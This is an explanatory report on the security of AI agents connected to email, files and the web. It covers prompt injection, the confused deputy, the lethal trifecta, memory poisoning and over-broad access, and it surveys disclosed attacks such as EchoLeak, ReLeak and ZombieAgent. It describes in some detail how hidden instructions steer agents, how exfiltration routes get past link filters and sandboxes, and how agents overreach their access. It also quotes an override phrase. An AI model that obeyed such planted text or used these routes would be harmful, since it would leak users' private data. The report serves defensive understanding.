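# Security of AI agents connected to email, files and the web, and the risk from compromised vendors and software

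## What is a connected AI agent, and why can an email give it orders?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions such as opening a file or sending a message. A connected agent can take those actions in services people already use for work, such as a company mailbox, a file store or the web. Outsiders wrote much of the text it works from, and the model can follow an instruction in that text as if its user had given it. The agent also depends on software packages and other companies, and an attacker who breaks into one of these may gain the agent's access without deceiving the model.

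A purchasing clerk at a small manufacturer, for example, might use an AI agent with access to her mailbox, the company's shared drive and a web browser. Suppliers send her quotes, delivery notices, invoices and occasionally a new bank account number. The shared drive holds the contracts, the order schedule and a comparison of every supplier's prices, which any of those suppliers would like to see.

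### The agent loop

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to check whether the castings supplier has moved its delivery date and, if so, to correct the order schedule. The assistant does this in a loop.

1. The program that runs the agent assembles the model's input, or context. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the clerk's request.
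2. The model produces output. Here the output is a tool call: the name of a tool, such as a mail search, with the arguments for it, such as the supplier's name.
3. The program carries out the call. The model only produces text; the program holds the credentials and contacts the mail server.
4. The program adds the result, in this case the full text of several emails, to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer context. Its next output may be another tool call, to open the schedule or change a date, and the loop goes on until the output is an answer for the clerk.

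*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop with two optional additions, a lookup in a store of reference documents and a written reasoning stage. Its explanation of the security problem starts from step 4. An agent keeps the system prompt, the clerk's request and the supplier's email in a single context, whereas conventional programs have isolated channels for different kinds of input. Separators mark where each part of the context begins, but the model processes everything as one sequence, and words in an email can imitate words from the clerk.

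### Connectors, tokens and tool servers

A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act in another service. The clerk's assistant has one for the mailbox and one for the drive, and each needs her permission. Users usually grant this permission through OAuth, a web standard that *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines. Before OAuth, a user who wanted one application to work inside another had to give it her password. The application could then reach everything the password protected, and she could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it.

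With OAuth, the clerk logs in at her mail provider and approves the assistant there. The provider then issues the assistant an access token, a string tied to a particular scope (what the holder may do) and lifetime. The assistant sends the token with each request, and the mail server checks it before responding. Many providers also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so the clerk doesn't have to approve it again each time.

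That is a real improvement on passwords, but a scope specifies a kind of action without specifying its purpose. Permission to send mail lets the agent reply to the castings supplier, but also lets it send the price comparison to a stranger. Common access tokens are also bearer credentials, which means anyone who holds one can use it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore lists token theft and replay as a separate threat from manipulation of the agent.

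The assistant also needs a way to find out which tools exist. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, the host is the application in front of the user, and a client inside it maintains a connection to each MCP server, the program that supplies the tools. A server can offer tools for the model to call, data for its context, and ready-made prompts. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project published a sample call with its July specification. The call names a tool, "search", gives the argument "otters", and identifies the calling application and its version, but it doesn't record whose words led to the search.

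The same announcement put downloads of the main MCP development kits at close to half a billion a month, though this counts software installs rather than people. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a better idea of everyday use. It reports that the company's Claude directory lists over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use daily. An administrator can now approve a connector once for a whole organisation, and employees receive it at their first login, so the clerk may have connectors she never chose.

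### Prompt injection

In September 2022 the programmer Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence from English to French. The sentence was an order to ignore the directions above it and output "Haha pwned!!", which the model did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks, and got the same result. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained that the trick was a security problem because developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string.

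Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the hostile text into the application. The clerk has little reason to attack her own assistant, so indirect prompt injection concerns her more. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working, without using the agent directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Text on the page could steer the chatbot even if it was invisible to the user. They also listed ways to deliver such text, including pages that rank well in a search engine, emails, and passages that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes in. They foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read mail, look up private data and send it out.

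Such an attack on the clerk could begin with an ordinary-looking invoice. A line below the total, in white text on a white page, says that the supplier's new terms require the latest price comparison in reply. The clerk asks the assistant to deal with the morning's invoices. Step 4 of the loop adds the whole invoice, including the hidden line, to the context. If the model then outputs a call to fetch the comparison, the program fetches it. The theft requires private data, untrusted content and an exit (a channel by which data can leave), a combination Willison later named the lethal trifecta.

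Models have become much harder to fool with crude orders like Goodside's. The invoice's wording matters because it presents the theft as part of the task. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports tests in which the attacker's text demanded the same forbidden action either bluntly or as a step that the user's task required. One model, Gemma 3 12B, never attempted the action under the blunt wording but attempted it in 57% of trials under the task-related wording. Across 27 models, the task-related wording led cheaper models to attempt the action in an average of 60% of trials and flagship models in 19%, with high outliers in both groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it. The sandbox blocked the action's real effect, so these figures measure how often a model goes wrong and are weak evidence of how often a company loses data.

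### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers had already faced a very similar problem. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input between quotation marks. In Willison's example, the visitor enters a username that begins with a quotation mark, followed by `drop table users;`. The quotation mark ends the quoted input early, so the database treats the rest as a command and deletes the table.

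Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the username. The query's structure is fixed before any input arrives, so whatever the visitor types can only be treated as a value. The database does not have to recognise an attack, because no input can become a command.

Willison hoped language models could likewise take instructions in one parameter and data in another. An OpenAI model of the time already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but injections in the input field still worked. Four days after naming the problem, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he considered parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

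*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no grammar that separates an instruction from a report of an instruction. Training also teaches models to follow instructions wherever they occur. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the underlying mechanism. A language model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, using the same operation for every part of the context.

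*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports measurements on nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Prompt engineering, prompt optimisation and fine-tuning all failed to produce a model that separated them reliably and remained useful. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model's architecture. Models represent each token as a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates those numbers for data tokens, so the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it is part of an instruction or data. Models with this change scored better on separation, even without safety training, but they still fall short of a parameterised query, which rules out the attack by construction. The evidence supports David C's cautious statement that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" better than it supports a claim that total mitigation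 is impossible.

Even a perfect separation would leave the clerk with a difficulty, because she wants many of her suppliers' requests met. If an email says "Please send the revised drawing to our Leeds office", the assistant should only report the request if she has asked for a summary, but should act on it if she has asked it to handle the supplier's queries. Wang and colleagues call such work context-dependent, since the agent has authority to decide its actions from what it finds along the way. They found that many defences did well on existing tests by suppressing the input that this work depends on. An assistant that never acted on emails would be safe from attacks by email but of little use to the clerk.

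### The confused deputy

The invoice attack doesn't use stolen passwords. The assistant has a valid token whose scope covers the drive and the mailbox, and both servers answer as they should. Hardy described the same pattern in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

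*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives the pattern an exact form. Let Priv(X) be the set of privileges that X holds, and let (o, r) be a right r over an object o. A confused deputy occurs with a user U and a deputy D when

- (o, r) is not in Priv(U),
- (o, r) is in Priv(D),
- U sends D a request, and
- D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

All four conditions hold when U is the sender of the invoice, D is the assistant, and (o, r) is the right to read the price comparison.

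*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, to mean an agent with more permissions than its logged-in user. For example, an employee who is not allowed to open the salary database could ask an agent that is. The remedy is for the agent to act with the employee's permissions. That would not help the clerk, who is already allowed to read the price comparison and send mail.

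Mellafe Zuvic's argument depends on the difference between authentication and authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines authentication as establishing who is making a request, and authorisation as deciding whether that request is allowed. A valid token establishes only who is making the request. Mellafe Zuvic examined three toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. She found that all three limit which tools an agent has, but none by default checks the values in a call against a policy before the call takes effect. A demonstration on a mock payment system used a scripted output, in place of a deceived model, to request that a merchant's payouts be redirected to the attacker's account. The account number was well formed, and LangChain's default code made the change.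 The finding is about the toolkits' defaults, since developers can add the missing check themselves.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with one from the user, who had none for the billing file. This works because separate parts of the compiler's code produce the two outputs, so a programmer can give each part the correct authority. A programmer can't do this for an agent, because the clerk's request and the supplier's text enter the same context and both influence the resulting tool call. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and relies more on limits outside the model, such as a reference monitor, a small mechanism that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect.

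### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model is a description of what a defender wants to protect and what an attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues give the version now standard in research on prompt injection, in which the defender wants to protect the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of the data the agent can reach. For the clerk, those actions are the orders, payments and messages that go out in her name, and the data is the contents of her mailbox and the drive.

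In the model, only the system prompt and the user's own typed request count as trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including emails, web pages, tool results, the output of other agents and the agent's saved memory. Files on the company's own drive are also untrusted, because many of them began as attachments from outside. Even the user's request can contain untrusted text, because the clerk may paste a supplier's paragraph into it.

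The attacker, in Mellafe Zuvic's phrase, "controls content, not code". They control the content of at least one untrusted channel, know how the system works, including its defences, and can keep revising the attack. They do not control the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the mechanism that enforces the rules.

**Hostile content** fits this description exactly. The attacker needs only the clerk's email address or a web page her assistant is likely to open. The attacker doesn't break into any system, and the attack succeeds only if the model produces the wrong output.

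An attacker inside the mailbox of a **compromised partner**, such as the castings supplier, can write from the correct address, in an existing thread, with real order numbers. The message is still untrusted text to the model, but it passes checks on the sender, and the clerk herself may believe it. If the attacker instead breaks into a **software vendor** that holds a token for her mailbox, they can present the token directly to the mail server. The assistant's defences can't stop this because the assistant isn't involved.

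**Tampered software** doesn't fit the description, because the attacker does control code. Some tampering still works through text. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that attackers can steer an agent towards malicious resources by poisoning the documentation the model uses to choose tools. Other tampering doesn't require misleading the model. A poisoned model file can run the attacker's code when a program loads it, or hide a trigger phrase that makes the model produce a tool call of the attacker's choosing. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a check on each tool call stops both triggered and injected calls. This holds only for actions that pass through the check, and a malicious package on the machine where the assistant keeps its tokens can copy them without doing so.

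## How does each added connection multiply the ways to fail?

The clerk connected her assistant to email, files and the web because most of her work involves all three. When a supplier emails her, for example, she looks something up on the drive and replies. An attacker can use the same route by sending an email that gets the assistant to find a file and send it back. Each new connection can also be combined with every earlier one, so the number of possible routes grows faster than the number of connections.

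### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the three elements that the invoice attack depends on: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. If the clerk's assistant read only text she had written, the hidden line in the invoice would never enter its context. If it couldn't open her drive or mailbox, it would have no price comparison to fetch. If it couldn't send anything out, a deceived model could still copy the comparison into a draft, but the supplier would never receive it. This protection works even when the attack fools the model completely. Detection can't guarantee this, and Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security because an attacker will find the remaining 1%.

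One connector can supply all three elements. The clerk's mailbox receives messages from strangers and holds private ones, and the assistant can send mail from it. In Willison's example, someone emails an assistant and asks it to forward password-reset messages and then delete them. He also describes GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, access private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

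Willison considers the exit, the agent's means of sending data out, generally the easiest element to remove, and vendors have usually fixed such flaws by closing one. But it is hard to list every exit, because an agent can leak data by loading an image, requesting a web page or showing the user a link to click. Claude's web-fetching tool can take in malicious instructions from a page and send out stolen data in the address it requests, and Claude's memories of past conversations supply the private data. Anthropic therefore restricted the tool to addresses typed by the user or returned by Claude's search tool. This rule blocks an instruction to add the user's answers to an attacker's address and visit it, but Willison reports that Ayush Paul still found a flaw in the design.

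The trifecta covers only data theft. Blue41, a security company, points out that agents now also make payments, delete files and write to databases. An attacker could use an email to make the clerk's assistant delete the order schedule, which would do damage without any data being sent out. Willison, posting as simonw (2025), raised a similar objection to a later design rule, the Rule of Two. He wrote in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can cause harm even without access to private data.

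Payment fraud may not need an instruction either. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied agents whose earlier conversation is replaced with a model-written summary when the context fills up. They tested a permission checker that works out from the user's request which actions to allow. In one test, the user named a payee and asked the agent to pay the rent, while a notice from the attacker gave a different account number as plain data. The checker never allowed a payment to the attacker's account when it worked from the user's own words, but when it worked from the summary, it allowed one in 91% of cases with one method of generating the rules and 59% with another. The test measured what the checker would permit, and no real money moved. The result still matters to a clerk who sometimes receives genuine changes of bank details, because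 the false notice contained nothing that looked like an instruction to the model.

### Counting the paths

Each path for data theft combines one source that an attacker can write to, one private store and one exit, so the number of paths is the product of the three counts. The clerk's assistant has three sources (mail, web pages and shared files), two stores (the mailbox and the drive) and three exits (sent mail, web requests and shared links), which makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths. The invoice attack uses the path from mail to the drive to sent mail.

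Suppose the company now connects the assistant to its ticket system, where customers report faults and staff discuss them. This adds one source, because customers can write to the system; one store, because it holds private notes; and one exit, because the assistant can post replies that customers read.

| Assistant's connections | Sources | Stores | Exits | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, drive and web | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
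| The same with the ticket system | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| Mail and drive, without the web | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Mail, drive and web, with every exit closed | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the 30 new paths uses the ticket system as source, store and exit. The other 29 combine it with the mail, the drive or the web, so a reviewer who examined only the ticket connector would miss them. If every connector could serve as all three, *n* connectors would give *n*³ paths, and doubling the number of connectors would multiply the number of paths by eight.

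These numbers count paths; they don't measure the probability of an attack. As an illustration, if each path had a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year and the paths were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%, before the ticket system was added and 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%, after. If all the paths depended on the same weakness in the model and succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 1% in both cases. Real paths fall between these extremes because they share a model but use different tools. The count also gives the same weight to an email that anyone can send and a shared file that few outsiders can edit. The count is useful for finding paths and for checking which ones a change would close.

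The elements of the trifecta are often spread across separate products. *Parasites in the Toolchain*, a 2025 analysis of 1,360 MCP servers, found that 121 had a tool that takes in outside content, 149 had one that reaches private data, and 89 had one that reaches the network. Most had none of these, so checking each server in isolation would flag few of them. A user can still complete the trifecta by connecting several servers that each supply a different element.

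### Permissions pool in one agent

An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or send with the permissions it holds across all its connectors. Text that arrives through any one connector can influence calls to all the others.

Without the assistant, the castings supplier can write to the clerk's mailbox but has no rights on the company's drive. The mail server and the drive each enforce their own permissions, and only the clerk carries information between them. The assistant holds a token for each and can move information between them without the clerk. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. Malicious instructions in any one of these systems could then make the agent take data from all of them. Keeping the systems on separate networks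 gives limited protection, because the agent is connected to all of them.

A flaw in the agent's own software can also expose several connected services, without the attacker needing a separate flaw in each. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act in web pages. The extension waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the problem high severity by default, and critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

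Agents also use more of their access than their tasks require. *OverAct* (2026) presents a benchmark of 720 episodes that compares the tools an agent calls with the minimum needed for a request, such as checking a bank balance. It predicts that agents will make more unnecessary calls when a request is vague, and that these calls will increase less than proportionally with the number of available tools. If that prediction holds, adding tools will increase the number of paths open to an attacker faster than it increases unnecessary calls.

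### Instructions that wait in memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation to use in the next. An injection that reaches this memory can still affect the assistant after the original email has left the context. Researchers have only recently begun to measure the risk. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks across conversations.

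Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) have since built one in *MemoryDojo*. They arranged office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. Each session began with a fresh context, to which the program added whatever the memory system retrieved. The attacker's only action was to append text to one tool result, normally in the first session. The researchers tested five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent in the main experiments.

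In the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of task, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When another model had refined the attacker's text for each system, the rates rose to between 30% and 71%. With Graphiti, which stores memories as a network of entities and relations, the refined text succeeded in 4% of runs during the session where the agent first read it, but in 30% during a later session. A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of those successes.

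Poisoned memories also multiplied, because when an agent acted on one, the memory system could save the new session as another poisoned entry. With A-MEM, which stores memories as linked notes, about 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the refined text retrieved at least one of these new entries. Deleting the original entry would therefore often leave the attack in place.

A fuller memory helped against the attack with some memory systems, but not all. Yang and colleagues ran 31 longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of task and began with about 48 harmless past conversations in memory. The refined attack never succeeded in a later session with the Letta memory system, but it succeeded in 45% of runs with Memora. It affected at most about 5% of individual later tasks with any system, so an owner might see many normal sessions before a bad one.

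The success of a planted memory also depends on the subject of the later request. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by planting false memories about the user through documents. When a later request concerned a related subject, the whole attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of tests of conversational behaviour and 3% to 66% of tests of agent actions. On unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 5% of the time. This selectivity suits fraud, because a false memory that the castings supplier has changed its bank account could go unnoticed until the clerk asked the assistant to pay that supplier.

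Companies already use the technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant promotional memories. The links sat behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI" and opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requested a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft didn't measure how often the prompts worked, and it notes that the results varied between assistants and over time. A supplier that used this technique successfully could bias the clerk's next comparison of quotes in its favor without stealing anything.

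A shared document can carry an instruction between sessions even if the assistant has no memory feature. An instruction in a specification on the drive can reach any assistant that later opens the file, and that assistant's user may have wider access than the clerk. A deceived agent that can edit files can also plant the instruction. Fei and colleagues give the example of a project instruction file that an agent can edit and the program loads in the next session as a message from the user.

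### Files that were hard to find

Connecting an agent to a file store can expose private information even without an attacker. Suppose a manager at the clerk's company shared a folder of salary plans with all staff years ago and forgot about it. The clerk has permission to open the folder but doesn't know it exists. If she asks her assistant about the company's purchasing plans for next year, its search may return the folder.

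*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports on how Microsoft 365 Copilot can expose sensitive information even though it shows employees only what they already have permission to see. The video was a sketch in which Copilot reveals to an employee that she is about to lose her job. People Matters' summary of the report lists the real causes of such exposure as outdated sharing settings, public links and groups with excessive permissions. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, said the designers of enterprise systems had relied on friction to deter curious people, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired". He said his company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access, though the summary gives no count.

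Hostile instructions make the problem worse. A thief inside the clerk's account once had to know where to look, but an attacker can now write a line in an invoice that tells the assistant to find anything about next year's budget.

Labels that exclude sensitive material from an agent can help, but they depend on the agent's software to enforce them. In early 2026 a fault let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. By that account, the access permissions worked, but the separate rule meant to keep the AI away from those messages failed.

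Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review, according to a study by Syskit, which sells Microsoft 365 management software.

### How much access companies grant

The best recent evidence comes from Nudge Security, which sells tools for monitoring the software and AI that employees use. Its figures come from records of customers' systems, while most other studies rely on what managers say. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports that among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Some platforms gave an agent its own account, but agents often ran on the OAuth grant or key of the employee who created them, with that employee's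 access to company data. The grants lasted until someone revoked them, often long after the employee had stopped using the tool. Nudge's customers are not a random sample of companies, and the article doesn't include the share of agents that used an employee's access.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 31% said their organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, and that most agreed agents often receive more access than their tasks need. 1Password, which sells credential management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information, and that at about four in ten organisations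 agents reached data beyond what anyone had approved.

AI agents also tend to keep their access after they finish a task. Delinea, an identity-security vendor, found that 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026).

Managers' confidence is a poor guide to how much access their agents have. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) found that 94% of enterprise IT and security leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access, meaning only the permissions the current task requires. Cequence sells protection for agents, so it benefits from an alarming gap. The Cloud Security Alliance asked a similar question earlier in the year and found that only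 57% had moderate or high confidence. The surveys differ too much for the exact percentages to be reliable, but all of these sources describe agents with more access than their work requires.

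## What happens when a hostile email or web page reaches the agent?

The attack hidden in the clerk's invoice must complete five stages to get the price comparison out of the company. The attacker delivers the text, and the assistant retrieves it while doing a task for the clerk. The model then follows the hidden instruction, collects the private data and sends it out. A defence that stops the attack at any one stage keeps the data from leaving. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly used an email to complete all five stages in products that large companies use.

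### The five stages

A hostile message is easy to deliver, and the clerk doesn't have to open it, because the assistant reads her mailbox through its own connection. Researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim never has to open the message, click a link or approve an action.

The text then sits in the mailbox until the program adds it to the model's context. Many assistants search the user's mail and files for passages relevant to the request and add the best matches, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker therefore wants text that will match a common request. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes a test in which the researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a market analysis, using white text on a white page. While Microsoft's Copilot worked on a draft in Word, it searched OneDrive, Microsoft's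 file store, found the analysis outside the folder that held the other sources, and used it. Word removes colour and font size before it sends a document's text to the model, so the model received the instructions like any other sentence.

For the attack to work, the agent must then obey the instructions. Agents often don't obey blunt orders, so attackers write instructions that look like part of the job. Måløy presented his instructions as requirements for tracking sources and keeping the document readable.

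An attacker can collect data through the agent's own tools and the user's permissions, without deciding in advance what to ask for. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack by the security company Varonis on the consumer version of Copilot. It started with one click on a genuine Microsoft link, which contained an instruction to keep fetching more instructions from the attacker's server. The attacker could therefore choose each new question after seeing the last answer. Copilot's safeguard against leaks covered only the first request, so the researchers got past it by telling Copilot to do everything twice. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

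Many of these attacks use an image link to send data to the attacker. Chat assistants usually write their replies in Markdown, a simple notation that can include a picture by giving its web address. When the browser displays the reply, it requests that address to get the picture. If the model has written the price comparison into the address, the attacker's server receives the comparison with the request and logs it, even if no picture exists.

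### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Security, an AI security firm, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works across a company's email, documents and chats. One email could make Copilot leak any data in its context. Aim's researchers considered it the first zero-click vulnerability found in an AI product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June, when Aim published the attack as EchoLeak. Willison (2025) identified it the same day as another case of the lethal trifecta.

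Microsoft already had two defenses to stop data from leaving Copilot, but the attack got past both, according to Information Security Buzz. The first removed links to outside sites from Copilot's replies, but it missed reference-style links, a less common Markdown form.

The second barrier was a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains the browser may load a page's content from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams and SharePoint Online were. The researchers found a way to make those services relay the data to the attacker, so the browser contacted only Microsoft, as the policy required.

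### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. The same team, now Cato AI Labs, studied Copilot again, using AI agents to write and test hostile emails. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three new zero-click attack chains on 3 December 2026.

All three attacks begin with an email to an employee, which Copilot later processes as part of a normal request. Copilot then follows the instructions in the email and retrieves information that the employee is allowed to see. Microsoft has a filter for this, which it calls XPIA protection after "cross-prompt injection attack", its term for indirect prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the filter failed to prevent the attacks. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot didn't carry out direct orders but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Mellafe Zuvic's tests found the same difference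 between blunt and task-related wording. Malicious instructions worded as ordinary requests are hard to filter out because genuine business email is full of requests.

The chains differ in how the data gets out.

1. **An image link through Bing.** Copilot puts the private data into the address of an image in its reply. When the browser loads the image, Microsoft's search engine Bing requests the address from the attacker's server, and the data goes with the request.
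2. **A link in a generated document.** Copilot creates a file containing a link with the data in its address, and saves it to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background services process the new file and open the link. This can happen after the chat has ended. The researchers reproduced it with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
3. **The code interpreter.** Copilot can write and run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's documentation says the sandbox blocks outgoing network traffic. The researchers found ways around the block, and the program sent the data straight to their server.

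Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft patched the code interpreter on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The image route, which most resembled EchoLeak, stayed open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it.

Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft's patches support Cato's account of the flaws. Microsoft rated the code interpreter flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity. Cato said an attacker could combine the three routes, but it didn't demonstrate all three together. It also said it knew of no affected customers.

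### Why the browser's rule left other exits open

A Content Security Policy applies only to the user's browser, where it limits which domains a page may contact. It doesn't control what a permitted server does after the browser contacts it, and it doesn't apply to requests that start on another machine.

In the first ReLeak chain, a Microsoft service made the request that reached the attacker, as Teams and SharePoint had in EchoLeak. In the other two, Microsoft's servers made the outgoing request without involving the clerk's browser, so blocking every outside image in every employee's browser would not have affected the document route or the code interpreter.

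Earlier attacks had revealed parts of this problem. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes an attack that Varonis disclosed in June 2026. The victim clicked a link that made Copilot search her mail or files. While the reply was still arriving, the browser acted on an image tag that Copilot should have made harmless. The image's address pointed to Bing's "Search by Image" feature, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, but Cato's researchers also found a route through Bing. The code interpreter had also been attacked before. In ChatMate, Rubrik Zero Labs used a malicious document to make Copilot run code, break out of its isolated sandbox and give a human attacker a live channel for sending it further prompts.

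Attackers can sometimes send stolen data to a domain the agent is allowed to contact. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant, in which a hostile message made the assistant submit the content of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's policy let the browser load images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form will store data that arrives in an image request. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

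An agent can also leak data without adding it to a link. In ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that The Hacker News also covers, the attacker supplied a list of prewritten links, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The agent spelled out the private data by opening the links in order. A rule against altering links wouldn't stop this, because the agent opens each one as the attacker wrote it.

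Attackers can also get data out without any trick with addresses. In a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a hostile agent searched the victim's Slack workspace for passwords, put them in a table and emailed them to the attacker. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how data could leave through Copilot's preview of HTML, the language of web pages. Microsoft has since patched that flaw.

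| Exit | What carries the data | What makes the final request | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image link through a relay | The image's address | A permitted service, such as Teams, SharePoint or Bing | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak |
| Image link to a permitted site | The image's address | The user's browser | Superhuman AI |
| Link in a generated file | The link's address | The vendor's background services | ReLeak |
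| Code interpreter | A program's network traffic | The vendor's sandbox | ChatMate, ReLeak |
| Ready-made links | The order in which the agent opens them | The agent's web access | ZombieAgent |
| Sent mail | The message | The mail service | Zenity's Slack demonstration |

These cases complicate Willison's advice that the exit is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. A vendor can easily close an exit that someone has found, but to close them all it has to check every component that can open an address or send a message, including components that other teams built for other purposes. The clerk's company can't inspect Microsoft's background services and can only decide which data and which untrusted messages the assistant may read.

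### Manus and the late warning

Some agents warn their owner when they find a hostile instruction. In October 2026, Salt Labs connected Manus, a general-purpose agent, to Gmail and tested this behavior. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Manus identified the hidden instruction in the first test email as malicious and told the owner.

The researchers concluded that Manus had begun to carry out the instruction before a safety mechanism interrupted it. If so, the protection depended on recognising the danger in time, and disguising the instruction might delay that.

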